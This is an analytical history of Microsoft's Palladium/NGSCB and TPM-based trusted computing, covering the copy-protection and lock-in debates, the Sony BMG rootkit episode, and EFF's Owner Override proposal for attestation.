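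He was no more reassuring about films. He said that Palladium and digital rights management (DRM) were separate and that neither required the other, but then called Palladium "a new and powerful way to enforce the rules that DRM specifies". Four of the project's engineers had argued, in a paper on what they called the darknet, that copy protection would not stop piracy, but the suspicion remained that Microsoft was building copy protection anyway.

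The promises also covered only Microsoft's own conduct. A user who clicked "I accept" to watch a film would have approved the studio's policy, even if she had no real alternative. Users were free to write another nexus, but it could not open files sealed under Microsoft's, and Schoen reported critics' fear that relying parties would distrust any nexus but Microsoft's by default.

Levy found that early opinion makers were giving Microsoft the benefit of the doubt, but the reaction after his article appeared was largely negative. This was partly because of Microsoft's antitrust record. In June 2001 a US appeals court had upheld the finding that the company illegally maintained its monopoly in PC operating systems, and Levy pointed out that a Windows-only Palladium would strengthen that monopoly, at least in the short run. Internet News' *Is Microsoft's Palladium a Trojan Horse?* said Microsoft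 would struggle to persuade sceptics that the project was not a plot for more control. Uncertainty about patents made the suspicion harder to answer. Microsoft planned to publish the technical details, but at the time of Schoen's briefing it had not decided its patent policy or said whether a rival system that used the new hardware would infringe. Linux could use Palladium in principle, but had no assurance that this would be legal.

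Some experts objected to the design itself, regardless of who built it. LinuxSecurity's *Cryptographers Sound Warnings on Microsoft Security Plan* reports that Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, thought an integrated security scheme was inevitable but criticized Microsoft's for denying users control over their keys. Bill Arbaugh, who had co-written a 1997 paper on the underlying technique, was more sympathetic. In eWeek's *Palladium Debate Heats Up*, he said that a big company's involvement was no reason to reject the idea, and that "the fundamental issue is giving users control". The Australian privacy commissioner, Malcolm Crompton, saw great potential for privacy and urged people to work with Microsoft.

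### The redesign and the cut

At WinHEC in May 2004, a year after the demonstration, Juarez announced that Microsoft was changing the design. Evers (2004) reported in *WinHEC* that businesses and software makers did not want to rewrite their code. The original design protected very small amounts of data in specially written agents. The new one would protect more, and existing programs would get some of the benefit without changes.

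Tom's Hardware (*Microsoft shelves security project NGSCB*) took this to mean that the project was dead, but Juarez told Naraine (*Microsoft*, 2004) that it was "alive and kicking". Outsiders had little information to judge by. Bechtold (*The Future of Microsoft NGSCB*, 2004) noticed that Microsoft had archived all its official information on the project. Cherry's analyst report (*NGSCB*, 2004) observed that Microsoft had never fully developed the old design and had revealed little about the new one. Cherry advised customers to leave NGSCB out of their plans until they saw documentation and working software.

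Microsoft promised details by the end of 2004 and then fell silent. In April 2005 it confirmed that it had postponed most of NGSCB. Longhorn would support the TPM and include a feature called secure startup, which became BitLocker. Greg Sullivan, a Windows product manager, told IT World Canada that this was "the first manifestation of the grand NGSCB plan" and that the rest might follow over time.

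### Protest and the other causes

Many people believe that public protest killed Palladium. The best witness for this view is Biddle, who led the project and, unlike most other commentators, had seen the internal arguments. In 2008, after leaving Microsoft, he wrote that negative perception had done more than anything else to end it. But he was looking back several years later at his own project, and blaming perception makes the design look better than blaming its requirements does.

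The timing fits his account poorly. Criticism was loud in the summer of 2002, but Microsoft pressed on for almost two years afterwards, giving a public demonstration and releasing a preview to developers. According to Microsoft, the hostility was fading from mid-2003, and several large companies had shown interest. The redesign came about six months after developers first received the software.

The press reports of 2004 attributed the retreat to developers' reluctance. eWeek's *Microsoft Modifying Palladium* reported that some vendors balked at major overhauls of their programs. Several of these articles relied on Juarez, however, so they are not independent confirmation, and Microsoft had good reason to prefer this explanation to distrust of Microsoft. Cram's guide is better evidence because she wrote it before the retreat, to encourage developers, and it still shows how much work they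 faced. Juarez's announcement also fits this explanation, since the redesign addressed the need to rewrite programs, while he offered nothing new on the critics' main demand, more control for owners.

Developers also had reason to wait because their customers could not yet buy the hardware. In March 2004 the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2004) called demand uncertain, because NGSCB needed both secure hardware that was not yet available and agents that used it. HP's security architect, Manny Novoa, had said in eWeek's 2003 article *Microsoft to Get More Control of the PC?* that manufacturers would probably sell PCs with and without the technology and let customers decide whether to pay extra. He expected it to take a couple of years before enough machines were in use. Few customers would pay extra for features that no programs used, and developers had little reason to write agents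 for PCs that hardly anyone owned. Microsoft did not expect much adoption in the first year either.

Microsoft revised the secure path from the keyboard in 2004 because of its cost and hardware requirements and because it was awkward to use. Protected windows also had to look distinctive enough for users to tell them from fakes drawn by malware.

Vista's delays explain the 2005 cut better than they explain the redesign. Microsoft had restarted much of Vista's development and wanted to ship the system in 2006, and reports at the time linked the smaller plan to that deadline. The security architecture was still being revised, so it was an obvious candidate to postpone. But the deadline cannot explain why Microsoft did not ship the rest of NGSCB after Vista was finished.

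NGSCB most likely failed mainly because it required new hardware and rewritten programs before it gave anyone much benefit. Vista's schedule then determined how little of it survived. Protest made the project harder to sell and may have discouraged Microsoft from reviving it. How much protest contributed to the failure is uncertain, but Biddle's testimony is a reason to think it had some effect. The evidence does not show that PC owners rejected NGSCB, because Microsoft never offered it to them. The reluctance that Microsoft reported came from businesses and software makers, who were concerned about the cost of rewriting programs.

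### BitLocker and the parts that returned

BitLocker encrypts the disk. On a PC with a TPM, it can seal the key to measurements of the firmware and the first parts of Windows to load, so a thief who starts a stolen laptop with another operating system finds only encrypted data. Jim Allchin, the head of Windows, gave the example of a laptop left in a taxi.

BitLocker avoided the obstacles that had stopped the larger plan. Programs needed no changes, because Windows decrypted files for them. IBM and HP already sold PCs with TPMs. The person or employer who bought the PC could benefit without waiting for banks or film studios to take part, because BitLocker did not have to report anything to them. But it protected much less than the larger plan would have, because once Windows was running, malware could read the files as easily as on an unencrypted disk.

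Some critics remained suspicious. In 2006 Anderson told a British parliamentary committee that the industry was putting TPMs into PCs to control copying and lock in customers. That same year, Schneier wrote that BitLocker was not a DRM system but could easily be turned into one.

Biddle led the team that built BitLocker and also started Microsoft's work on a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system that can keep several operating systems separate on one machine. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, said in April 2005 that the company's new virtualization technology would build on NGSCB. By May 2006, according to eWeek's *When Will Microsoft Be Trusted?*, the NGSCB developers had become the System Integrity Team.

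Microsoft brought back other pieces of Palladium over the following decade. Windows 8 recorded measurements of its start-up in the TPM, Windows 8.1 added a form of attestation for certificates, and Windows 10 introduced Device Guard, which can use a hypervisor to protect the checks on what code may run. None of these required software makers to split their programs in two.

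## Copy protection and the charge of "treacherous computing"

In the summer of 2002 Palladium was only a plan and few PCs had the security chip, so critics had to argue from specifications, briefings and the past conduct of the companies involved. That August, Schneier (2002) wrote in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that nothing in computer security had drawn so much comment in a very long time. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the technology "treacherous computing" because he thought it would make computers systematically disobey their owners. Copy protection started the dispute, but most of the critics' arguments concerned ordinary documents and programs.

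### Lock-in, censorship and free software

In the message *TCPA / Palladium FAQ* (2002), Anderson sent a cryptography mailing list a link to his FAQ on 26 June, within days of Newsweek's article on Palladium. The first version was translated into twelve languages, and he revised it in August 2003. He thought the music and film industries might gain a little from trusted computing, but he expected companies that already dominated the software market to gain more.

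Anderson's main example was a law firm that wants to replace Microsoft Office with its free rival OpenOffice. In 2003 the firm only had to install the new programs, train its staff and convert its files. He asked readers to imagine the same firm five years later, when perhaps a thousand clients have sent it protected documents. To move those documents to other software, the firm would need a signed digital certificate from every client. He expected it to give up and pay Microsoft's higher prices.

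The example relies on a result from software economics: a software company is worth about as much as its customers would have to spend, in total, to leave it. Suppose that leaving Office costs the law firm $50,000. Over the years, Microsoft can charge the firm up to about $50,000 more than a rival would before the firm would save money by leaving. If the firm must also spend $100 in staff time on each of the thousand permissions, Microsoft can charge up to about $150,000 more, even though Office has not improved.

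Competitors had traditionally fought lock-in by working out each other's file formats, as the makers of Word and WordPerfect did. Anderson pointed out that the law gives them the right to try but no guarantee of success, and that they would have no chance with encrypted files if they lacked the keys. Printer makers were already using authentication chips in ink cartridges to keep out cheap refills, but each had to develop its own hardware, which most software companies could not afford. Trusted computing would let every software company tie products together in this way.

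Anderson's argument about censorship supposes that media players regularly download a blacklist of pirated songs and refuse to play them. Adding an entry to the list would be enough to block any other file, and he expected courts and governments to notice. The police might first obtain an order against a picture of child abuse. Next, someone suing for libel might obtain one against a document, and eventually a dictator's secret police could delete everything a dissident had ever written on her computer.

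Anderson also thought that trusted computing would undermine the General Public License (GPL), the licence for Linux and many other free programs. Anyone who distributes a modified version of a GPL program must publish the source code so that others can modify it too. Anderson imagined a company getting its own version of Linux approved and publishing the code as the GPL requires. Users could still change the code, but their versions would lack approval and would not work with protected services. He feared that programmers would stop volunteering if companies could profit from their work in this way.

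Anderson accepted that owners could switch the technology off. But he compared them to people who used Word because all their colleagues sent them Word documents. He wrote that by 2008 the consequences of switching it off might be "simply intolerable".

In his October 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Stallman took this argument further. He warned that programs would keep downloading new rules, so the terms a user had studied and accepted could change after she came to depend on the program. In one of his examples, a boss emails an employee an order to shred documents that auditors need. She could forward the email to a reporter, but the reporter's computer would not open it. Stallman called for organised opposition because he thought individuals acting alone would face strong pressure to accept the technology and could not solve the problem by declining it.

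### The Hollings bill

On 21 March 2002 Senator Fritz Hollings of South Carolina, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill to require copy protection in consumer devices. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002), would have given device makers, copyright owners and consumer groups about a year to agree on a security standard. The Federal Communications Commission would have made their agreement binding or, if they failed to agree, written a standard itself. It would then have been illegal to sell a "digital media device" without the standard technology or to remove that technology from a device.

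The bill defined such a device as any hardware or software that reproduces copyrighted works in digital form, displays them, or retrieves and transfers them. That covers every PC and many programs. Under the bill, publishers could not have stopped people from copying broadcasts for use at home, and any software in the standard had to be open source. But a user who changed that software to remove the protection would have broken the law. A slide from USENIX's 2002 presentation *S. 2048* warned that the bill would probably outlaw open-source media players and even general-purpose computers.

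Lucky Green, an activist who had coordinated the effort that broke the security system for GSM mobile phones, connected the bill to the chip. According to the abstract of *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance*, his talk at the hacker conference DEF CON that August, Green (2002) expected the chip to stop owners from ever again copying data that media companies wanted to protect. He also said that the Hollings bill would ban the sale of PCs that did not meet the alliance's specifications. Anderson, who named the chip "Fritz" after the senator, likewise wrote that Hollings was trying to make the alliance's technology compulsory.

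The bill never mentions the alliance or its chip. The bill's standard did not yet exist, and the chip would have been only one candidate for it. The computer industry did not back the bill either. CCIA (2002), a trade association of computer and communications companies, said the bill would freeze innovation without preventing illegal copying. Anderson himself noted that Intel opposed it and that Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, wanted the government to leave DRM to the industry. The bill failed, and Hollings lost his chairmanship.

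### Safford's reply and the disputes of fact

In October 2002 Safford answered Anderson, Green and Bill Arbaugh point by point. He defended only the chip and left Palladium's defence to Microsoft. He personally thought DRM was "stupid", because it could never be effective and took away rights that consumers already had.

In the first version of his FAQ, Anderson wrote that the chip checked a PC's hardware against an approved list and its software against a list of revoked serial numbers. Green's slides included both lists too. Safford's most damaging objection was that neither list appeared in any of the alliance's specifications or in any product on sale. AARG!Anonymous (2002), a pseudonymous contributor to the cryptography mailing list, had already made this objection in August in *USENIX Security TCPA/Palladium Panel Wednesday*, asking Green whether he had inside information about a future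 version or was merely trying to put pressure on the alliance.

The first FAQ also claimed that the chip would keep searching for pirated operating systems after its owner switched it off. Anderson concluded that the US government could shut down Saddam Hussein's PCs in a war. Safford replied that the chip did none of this. On IBM's machines, it sat on a small separate board that the owner could unplug.

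Safford called the argument about the GPL "pure invention" as well. The alliance did not certify software, and most uses of the chip required no certificate. IBM's code for the chip already ran on Linux, and the company was preparing to release it under the GPL.

Finally, he argued that the chip was a poor tool for DRM because its designers had not built it to resist attacks by its owner. The alliance's security evaluation target explicitly excluded resistance to physical tampering.

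Safford was right about what the specification contained. In August 2003 Anderson described the chip as passive and dropped the claim about switching it off. He kept the claim about the lists but now said that Microsoft's nexus would check them, although Schoen's notes on Palladium describe no such check. Arbaugh also called the TPM "a passive device" in 2005 slides published by USENIX, an association of computer systems researchers.

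A weaker form of Anderson's argument about the GPL still holds. A bank or film studio that accepts only the hashes on its own list will reject a modified copy of Linux, even if no official body certifies software. But this depends on what such organizations choose to require, and in 2002 they had no such requirements.

### What the hardware would later permit

Some critics objected to what the hardware would make possible, regardless of what the specification contained. Adam Back, another contributor to the mailing list, replied to AARG!Anonymous less than two hours later. Back (2002) distinguished the functions that the companies had documented from those that anyone could add once the hardware locked owners out of its most privileged layer. He wrote that a function's absence from the first version was no safeguard against its later deployment. He judged what was likely from past conduct,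 citing Intel's serial number, Microsoft's behaviour towards competitors, and the record and film industries' lobbying for stricter copyright laws.

An exchange at a USENIX conference on 7 August gave him some support. *Utilizing Palladium against software piracy* (Green, 2002) reports that Peter Biddle said his team knew of no way to use Palladium against software copying, had told Microsoft's anti-piracy group so several times, and did not intend to use it for that purpose. Green thought of several ways and wrote them up overnight, and the next day his patent agent filed an application covering them. If the patent office granted it, Microsoft would need his permission to use those methods.

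Biddle may have been sincere in describing his team's plans, but three months later a paper he co-wrote called tying a program to one machine an easier problem than protecting music or films. The paper did not say that Palladium would do this, but it makes his assurance look like a statement about what Microsoft had decided, which the company could later change.

Safford compared the critics to governments that wanted to ban encryption because terrorists might use it. Stallman later answered a similar comparison by contrasting trusted computing with GNU Privacy Guard, a free encryption program. The recipient of a message encrypted with GNU Privacy Guard can decrypt it and then copy, edit or forward it, whereas trusted computing could let the sender prevent the recipient from doing anything but read it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation made a similar distinction in 2003 when it proposed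 Owner Override, which would have let owners control what their machines reported.

Neither side's standard of proof was much help to anyone deciding whether to buy the chip. Almost any general-purpose technology would pass if critics could object only to documented functions, and almost all would fail if critics could object to every function that someone could add. The comparison with GNU Privacy Guard is more useful because it is about what the owner would lose.

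### Why one broken machine is enough

The paper that Biddle helped to write in November 2002 gave a different reason to doubt that trusted computing would make Hollywood's films safe. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. The four authors worked at Microsoft, though they wrote in their own names. They made three assumptions:

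1. Some of the people who receive any widely distributed work will have it in a form that they can copy.
2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people to one another.

It follows that a film studio cannot be content with protection that works on nearly every machine. Suppose that it sells a film to a million people and that each of them independently has a chance of 1 in 100,000 of extracting an unprotected copy. The chance that nobody succeeds is

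(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. To have an even chance of keeping the film off the darknet, the studio would have to reduce each buyer's chance to about 1 in 1.4 million. Once a single copy is out, everyone else can download it without breaking any protection at all.

Better hardware solves only part of this problem. Biddle and colleagues distinguished systems in which one successful attack works on every machine from systems in which an attacker has to start again on each one. DVD encryption was the first kind, and the program that broke it spread around the world on websites and even T-shirts. Giving each chip its own keys makes the second kind possible, but a pirate still needs to break only one chip to copy a film and share it.

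A bank is in a better position. An attacker who breaks into one customer's PC may empty her account, but the other customers' accounts stay as safe as they were. The paper accordingly applied its argument to mass-market works and excluded military, industrial and personal secrets. (Comparisons between DRM and controls on AI chips face the same question, whether one broken device defeats the control everywhere or only on that device.)

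The conclusion also depended on how well the darknet worked. Lawsuits had closed Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, by targeting its central index. If people could share files only within isolated groups of friends, even weak copy protection would be highly effective. But the groups overlap, and Biddle and colleagues expected a student to carry files between her family, her dormitory and her old school friends. They thought that songs already spread easily, but that most people would still rather pay a few dollars to rent a film than go to the trouble of downloading it.

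Biddle and colleagues expected laws like the Hollings bill to fail. One proposal was to make every player check for watermarks, hidden signals in a song or film, and block unauthorised copies. A detector makes a player less useful, so companies would include one only if the law required it. Pirates would soon learn to strip out the watermarks, and consumers would have paid for hardware that became useless within days. Biddle and colleagues thought sellers would do better to compete with the darknet on price and convenience. A protected song restricts the buyer in ways that a pirated one does not, so a shop would probably earn more by selling songs without protection.

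This undermines Green's prediction about copying more than Anderson's about lock-in. The law firm will not find its clients' documents on a piracy site, and it will not risk its reputation by breaking their encryption. Biddle and colleagues themselves noted that corporations mostly try to obey the law. Protection that a determined teenager could break can therefore still keep a law firm from changing its word processor.

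### Sony BMG's hidden software

Record companies continued to put copy protection on CDs even though it could not keep songs off the internet. Halderman and Felten argue in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* that Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, had other aims. If a customer cannot copy a CD for a friend, the friend may buy one. If the customer cannot move songs to her iPod, the company may be able to charge her for that. The copy-protection software can also show advertisements on her PC or collect information about her listening.

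Sony BMG used two protection systems, XCP and MediaMax, from two small suppliers. The US consumer protection regulator, the FTC (2007), counted sales of about 3 million CDs with XCP and 14 million with MediaMax. When a customer put an XCP disc into a Windows PC, an installer started automatically. While she read the licence agreement, the installer searched for nearly 200 known copying programs. If one was running, she had 30 seconds to close it before the installer ejected the disc. If she accepted the licence, XCP installed software that blocked other programs from reading the disc, and a rootkit, a tool that intruders use to hide their presence on a machine. MediaMax installed itself before showing its licence, and stayed on the PC even if she declined.

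On 31 October 2005 the programmer Mark Russinovich revealed that he had found the rootkit on his own PC while testing a detection tool. Researchers soon found that the rootkit made PCs easier to attack, that both systems secretly reported customers' use of the discs, and that the discs came with no way to remove the software. Sony BMG then recalled the XCP discs and issued removal tools. Halderman and Felten discovered that both tools left a security hole that let a malicious website run any program on the customer's PC. Customers could easily bypass the copy protection by holding down the Shift key as they inserted the disc, or by covering its outer edge with a felt-tip marker.

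Neither system used a TPM, so the affair is not evidence about the chip. It does support Back's view that critics should consider companies' past behavior. Halderman and Felten say customers were angry partly because the company had chosen these risks deliberately and partly because nobody expects a music CD to contain software. They also identify a conflict that trusted computing would not have removed. A PC's owner protects herself by knowing and controlling what software it runs, but DRM of this kind works only if she cannot do so. On an ordinary PC, XCP had to hide from Windows as a virus does, whereas NGSCB would have shielded a music player's memory from Windows without such concealment.

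Sony BMG settled with the FTC in January 2007 without admitting wrongdoing. "Consumers' computers belong to them," FTC chairman Deborah Platt Majoras said in the agency's announcement. The company had to exchange discs, pay up to $150 for damage to a customer's PC, and provide working removal tools. It could keep selling protected CDs if it disclosed the restrictions on the packaging and obtained consent before installing anything. The settlement dealt with secrecy and insecure software, but not with Stallman's complaint that consent means little when customers have to take the terms or go without.

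Copy protection on purchased music disappeared soon afterwards. Looking back on 2008, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) suggested that people might remember it as the year online music went DRM-free, and credited the darknet paper with foreseeing why such protection fails. The paper's economic advice may not have been the only reason for the change. Record companies also wanted to prevent any one DRM supplier from dominating online music, and Sony sold music players that competed with Apple's. Other industries, including makers of PC games, still used copy protection, which customers continued to break.

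### How the predictions fared

The critics put dates on several of their warnings. Stallman's had no date, but he reviewed it himself in 2015 and again in 2022.

| Prediction | Made by | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New motherboards will carry the chip from early 2003 | Green, 2002 | Largely right. IBM was already selling PCs with it, and by 2008 it was standard in new business machines. |
| Owners will never again be able to copy what media companies want to protect | Green, 2002 | Wrong. Copying continued, and online music shops gave up copy protection. |
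| By about 2008, clients' protected documents will tie law firms to Microsoft Office | Anderson, 2003 | Wrong. In 2008 a study for the German economics ministry found no end-user software for the technology. |
| By 2008, switching trusted computing off may cost too much to bear | Anderson, 2003 | Wrong for PCs. Hardly any programs or services depended on it. |
| In 2010, the US president may have a button that turns off China's PCs | Anderson, 2003, who called it a slight exaggeration | Wrong. China had acted against foreign-made TPMs in 2006. |
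| Media companies will use trusted computing to make downloads play on only one computer | Stallman, 2002 | Wrong for the TPM up to 2015, by his own account. |

In his 2015 postscript, Stallman called the TPM "a total failure" for checking that a PC would enforce DRM. He wrote that publishers were using other methods and that the chip's only remaining uses were innocent, such as detecting secret changes to a PC's software. He concluded that the TPMs then on sale were not dangerous. This was close to Safford's position in 2002 that the chip's obvious use was to protect its owner's keys and files.

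Stallman changed his mind again in a 2022 postscript. He wrote that the newer TPM2 does support remote attestation and can support DRM, so the threat had become "terrifyingly real". He did not name any film or music service there that uses TPM2 in this way. His example of attestation in use comes from phones, where Google's checks stop some banking apps from running on modified versions of Android.

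The failed predictions are weaker evidence against the critics' reasoning than the table may suggest. Anderson was describing what would happen once most people used trusted computing, but NGSCB never became widely used. His forecast of adoption was wrong, so nobody learned whether widespread use would have made law firms captives of Microsoft. The protests may also have helped prevent the outcomes the critics predicted.

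Hardware-backed restrictions did take hold on devices other than the PC. In 2003 Anderson already cited game consoles such as the PlayStation 2 and the Xbox, which used authentication chips to keep out other companies' accessories. By 2015 Stallman saw locks that prevented changes to the software in phones, cars, televisions and some PCs with ARM processors, and he thought they were just as bad as he had expected. Video services also adopted hardware protection. Google's Widevine and Microsoft's PlayReady can decrypt a film inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. Many services send their highest-resolution video only to devices with such protection.

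Technical strength does not explain where copy protection succeeded. Programmers broke the encryption on DVDs within a few years, yet Biddle and colleagues wrote that protected DVDs had succeeded beyond the industry's wildest expectations. DivX, a rival system that rented films on disc under stricter terms, failed. DVDs and consoles were new products, and their restrictions came with something that buyers wanted. Sony BMG, by contrast, added restrictions to the CD, which customers had been using freely for more than twenty years.

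## Owner Override: the proposal to let owners control the report

In October 2002, staff of the digital rights group EFF met members of the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance and Intel staff working on LaGrande, Intel's own trusted computing hardware. The companies asked how they could redesign the technology so that it mainly helped users trust their own computers. Seth Schoen's first answer appeared in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). He called it Owner Override because it would let an owner override rules others had set on her machine, such as one that kept her from reading a sealed file. A year later, in his analysis for EFF, he applied the idea to attestation.

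### What Schoen accepted and what he opposed

Schoen thought memory curtaining, secure input and output, and sealed storage would each help against real attacks, and he did not want to stop trusted computing. He expected the new PCs to still run old and unapproved programs, because once the hardware keeps programs from interfering with one another, nobody has to decide which ones to ban. Neither the chip nor Microsoft's system included a way to spy on users.

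Schoen objected to attestation because outsiders had never been able to find out for certain what software a PC was running, and he thought owners usually benefited from this uncertainty. When MSN, Microsoft's web portal, briefly refused to serve pages to rival browsers, users got in by making their browsers identify themselves as Microsoft's. The developers of Samba, a free program, studied how Windows file servers communicate and wrote a replacement that Windows PCs treat as a Windows server. Neither method would work if the website or the PC could require attestation. Schoen pointed out that a site might require it for reasons other than security, such as making sure that its visitors' software displays its advertisements.

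He also thought DRM depended more on attestation than on the other three features. Curtaining and sealing can keep a film inside an approved player, but without attestation a studio cannot check which player is requesting the film, and may send it to one that saves an unprotected copy.

Attestation can reduce competition even if nobody intends it to, as Schoen (2004) explained in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*. Before a bank accepts a new combination of software, someone has to study its security, which might cost millions of dollars, so the bank will start with the combinations that most customers use. Samba's developers could make their program compatible at their own expense, without Microsoft's help. But under attestation, a rare system stays locked out until the bank pays for a study that would serve few of its customers, and being locked out makes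 the system rarer still. The legal scholar Stefan Bechtold, who followed the dispute on the blog of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, thought EFF should have admitted that every known remedy had drawbacks, but he had found no good reply to this argument about costs (Stanford CIS, 2005).

### Why a voluntary report can be coercive

Some developers of trusted computing answered that attestation was voluntary, since an owner could always decline to send a report. Schoen replied in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (December 2003) with a comparison from the economist Thomas Schelling. A secret ballot protects a voter because she cannot prove how she voted, so nobody can usefully bribe or threaten her. If she could choose to get a certificate of her vote, her employer could demand it and punish her for not having one.

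An example with invented numbers shows how the pressure builds. A user values the free choice of her software at 10 and access to each of three services at 4. At first no service asks for an attestation, so she has both, for a total of 22. Then one service after another demands proof that she runs approved software. If she agrees, she loses the 10 but keeps all three services.

| Services that demand attestation | Value if she refuses | Value if she agrees | Her better choice |
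| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 10 + 8 = 18 | 12 | Refuse |
| Two | 10 + 4 = 14 | 12 | Refuse |
| Three | 10 + 0 = 10 | 12 | Agree |

One service can't get the owner to give up something worth 10 to her by withholding something worth 4, but three services together can, because they withhold 12. She agrees voluntarily and is better off than if she had refused, but she is still 10 worse off than before the services asked. The example assumes that she has no cheap way to avoid the choice, such as using a second PC for these services.

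Attestation can also harm people who never agree to it. Once most customers can send an attestation, a service loses little by turning the rest away. Schoen noted that someone with an unusual operating system may then lose access to services she already uses because other people opted in.

Unlimited Freedom's anonymous *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003) argued that EFF was comparing attestation with the wrong alternative. EFF assumed that the same services would exist either way, but some companies might offer a service only if they could check the customer's software. The example above can be extended to cover this objection. If attestation also brings new services worth 4 each, the user who agrees has 12 plus 4 for each new service. Two would bring her to 20, still below her original 22, and three to 24. So the harm depends on how many new services attestation makes possible and how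 many existing ones merely add a condition, neither of which anyone could know in 2003.

Others doubted that refusing to deal with someone amounts to control. In *example*, a thread about secure kernels on the cryptography mailing list, Arbaugh (2003) wrote that attestation only lets the remote party judge whether a configuration is acceptable. The Berkeley computer scientist David Wagner (2003) accepted in the same thread that the control was indirect, but maintained that attestation gave remote parties control over a computer that they could not otherwise have. Arbaugh replied that strong authentication, which proves who someone is, has the same result, because the remote party either communicates or doesn't. But when a bank checks a customer's browser, it gives her a reason to change browsers that an identity check would not.

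Wagner also distinguished between attestation directed by the owner and attestation directed by a third party, in a passage that Schoen (2003) quoted in his reply, *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*. An owner might use the first kind to check from work that nobody has tampered with her PC at home. Wagner saw no conflict of interest there, and thought the controversy was about the second kind.

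### How the override would work

Schoen proposed one change to the TPM in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, a December 2003 column for Linux Journal. An owner physically at the machine should be able to make the chip sign register values of her choice. The toy register from the beginning ends at 5 if the software is as the bank expects and at 15 if someone has altered the second piece. If a customer has altered that piece herself and the bank accepts only 5, the override would let her make the chip sign 5.

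1. The bank sends a fresh random number, 6041, and asks for the register values.
2. The customer gives the override command by a physical action at the PC and proves that she is its owner, for example with a password.
3. She tells the TPM to report 5.
4. The TPM signs 6041 and 5, and the PC sends a log that gives 5 when the bank replays it.

The bank could not distinguish the owner's false report from a true one. A virus could not send a false report, because the specifications already required the hardware to distinguish a physical action from a software command. An employee could not send one from an office PC either, since her employer is the owner and holds the password. The attestation would still have some value to the bank, but it would show only that the software had not changed without the owner's knowledge, rather than that it had not changed at all.

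That is not quite true of a single false report, because if a virus has also infected the customer's PC, her chosen 5 conceals the virus along with her own change. Days before EFF's analysis appeared, two researchers in Germany had published a version that avoids this problem. In *Improving End-user Security and Trustworthiness of TCG-Platforms*, Kursawe and Stüble (2003) proposed that the owner give the TPM a rule for substituting one value for another. Here the rule would be to report 5 whenever the register holds 15. If a virus then alters the third piece so that it measures 8 instead of 7, the register ends at 16. The rule doesn't cover 16, so the bank receives the true value and can raise the alarm.

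Kursawe and Stüble also had the TPM attach the true values, encrypted so that only the chip's manufacturer could read them. If a customer later sued the bank over a loss, the manufacturer or a court could find out which program she had used. Bechtold compared this to changing the kind of legal right the bank has. The bank could no longer refuse a customer because of her software, but she would bear the loss if unsupported software had caused it. Bechtold (2004), in *Owner Override III*, doubted that this would always be enough, because some providers need to know what a user is running before they serve her. For example, a film studio gains little from learning afterwards that a customer's player made copies.

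Schoen listed the benefits of trusted computing that his own version would lack. Players could still cheat in online games by modifying the program to show information that the rules keep hidden. Projects such as SETI@home, which spread a calculation over volunteers' PCs, could not rely on the volunteers' software to return genuine results or keep data secret. Bechtold (2003) observed in *Owner Override and Distributed Computing* that such projects need to identify and exclude malicious participants. Rules that protect users from their own mistakes would also remain hard to enforce. Schoen argued that PCs had never offered any of these benefits, so owners would lose nothing they already had.

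He acknowledged that some people wanted these things for legitimate reasons. The developers of Netrek, an old open-source game, wanted outsiders to write compatible programs, but they also wanted to stop cheating, so their servers accepted only approved copies. People who modified the public source code could not play with their modified version.

### Objections to the override

Ed Felten supported Owner Override, writing in Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* that it would largely remove the downside of trusted computing and keep most of the security. The Linux news site LWN agreed with the aim in *The EFF's report on trusted computing* (2003) but doubted that many users would learn to perform overrides safely. Schoen later acknowledged that nobody had yet researched how to present the choice to users.

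The companies resisted, and their most substantial objection was that some businesses want to be held to their promises. One firm may share trade secrets with another under a contract and rely on the other firm's PCs to restrict copying. An override would let the second firm break its promise undetected, so the promise would be worth less to both firms.

Schoen took this seriously and looked for designs that would help such firms but not a company that wanted to police the public. One idea was a TPM that let only named parties check its reports, after the two organisations had registered with a third party outside the network. Another was to make each report slow to verify, which would be practical for a firm that checks a few partners but not for a website with millions of visitors. He had not worked out a mechanism for the first idea, and he was unsure whether the second would work, since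 services might find another way to tell which software a PC ran.

Unlimited Freedom called the override illogical. It argued that letting owners choose the contents of a report was like fixing certificates by letting anyone forge them, and that EFF might as well have asked the industry to remove attestation. The comparison is accurate for a relying party that distrusts the owner, but it overlooks that a virus still could not forge a report. Unlimited Freedom also noted that sealed storage, which EFF accepted, can lock a user's files to one program without attestation.

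Bechtold made a similar point about services in *Owner Override*, describing a program that seals a secret shared only with the provider. The provider then deals only with programs that have the secret, and overriding the attestation doesn't reveal it, so the proposal didn't stop providers from refusing other programs. The proposal also blocked too much, because it disabled every use in which the user might be malicious. Some laws against bypassing copy protection might forbid it.

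Bechtold suggested keeping the reports truthful and regulating their use instead. A provider could reject software for security reasons but not to shut out a competitor. AOL, for example, could not turn away Yahoo's messaging program if it was as secure as AOL's own. The settlement of the US antitrust case against Microsoft contained a similar rule. Bechtold acknowledged that a company can easily present a commercial motive as a security concern. He did not choose between his approach and EFF's, but guessed that lawyers would prefer his and technologists would prefer EFF's.

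A reader of Felten's post asked why owners needed the companies' permission, since people had long installed chips in game consoles to bypass the consoles' restrictions. Another commenter answered that an owner should not have to attack her own computer, that such attacks are expensive, and that later hardware might resist them.

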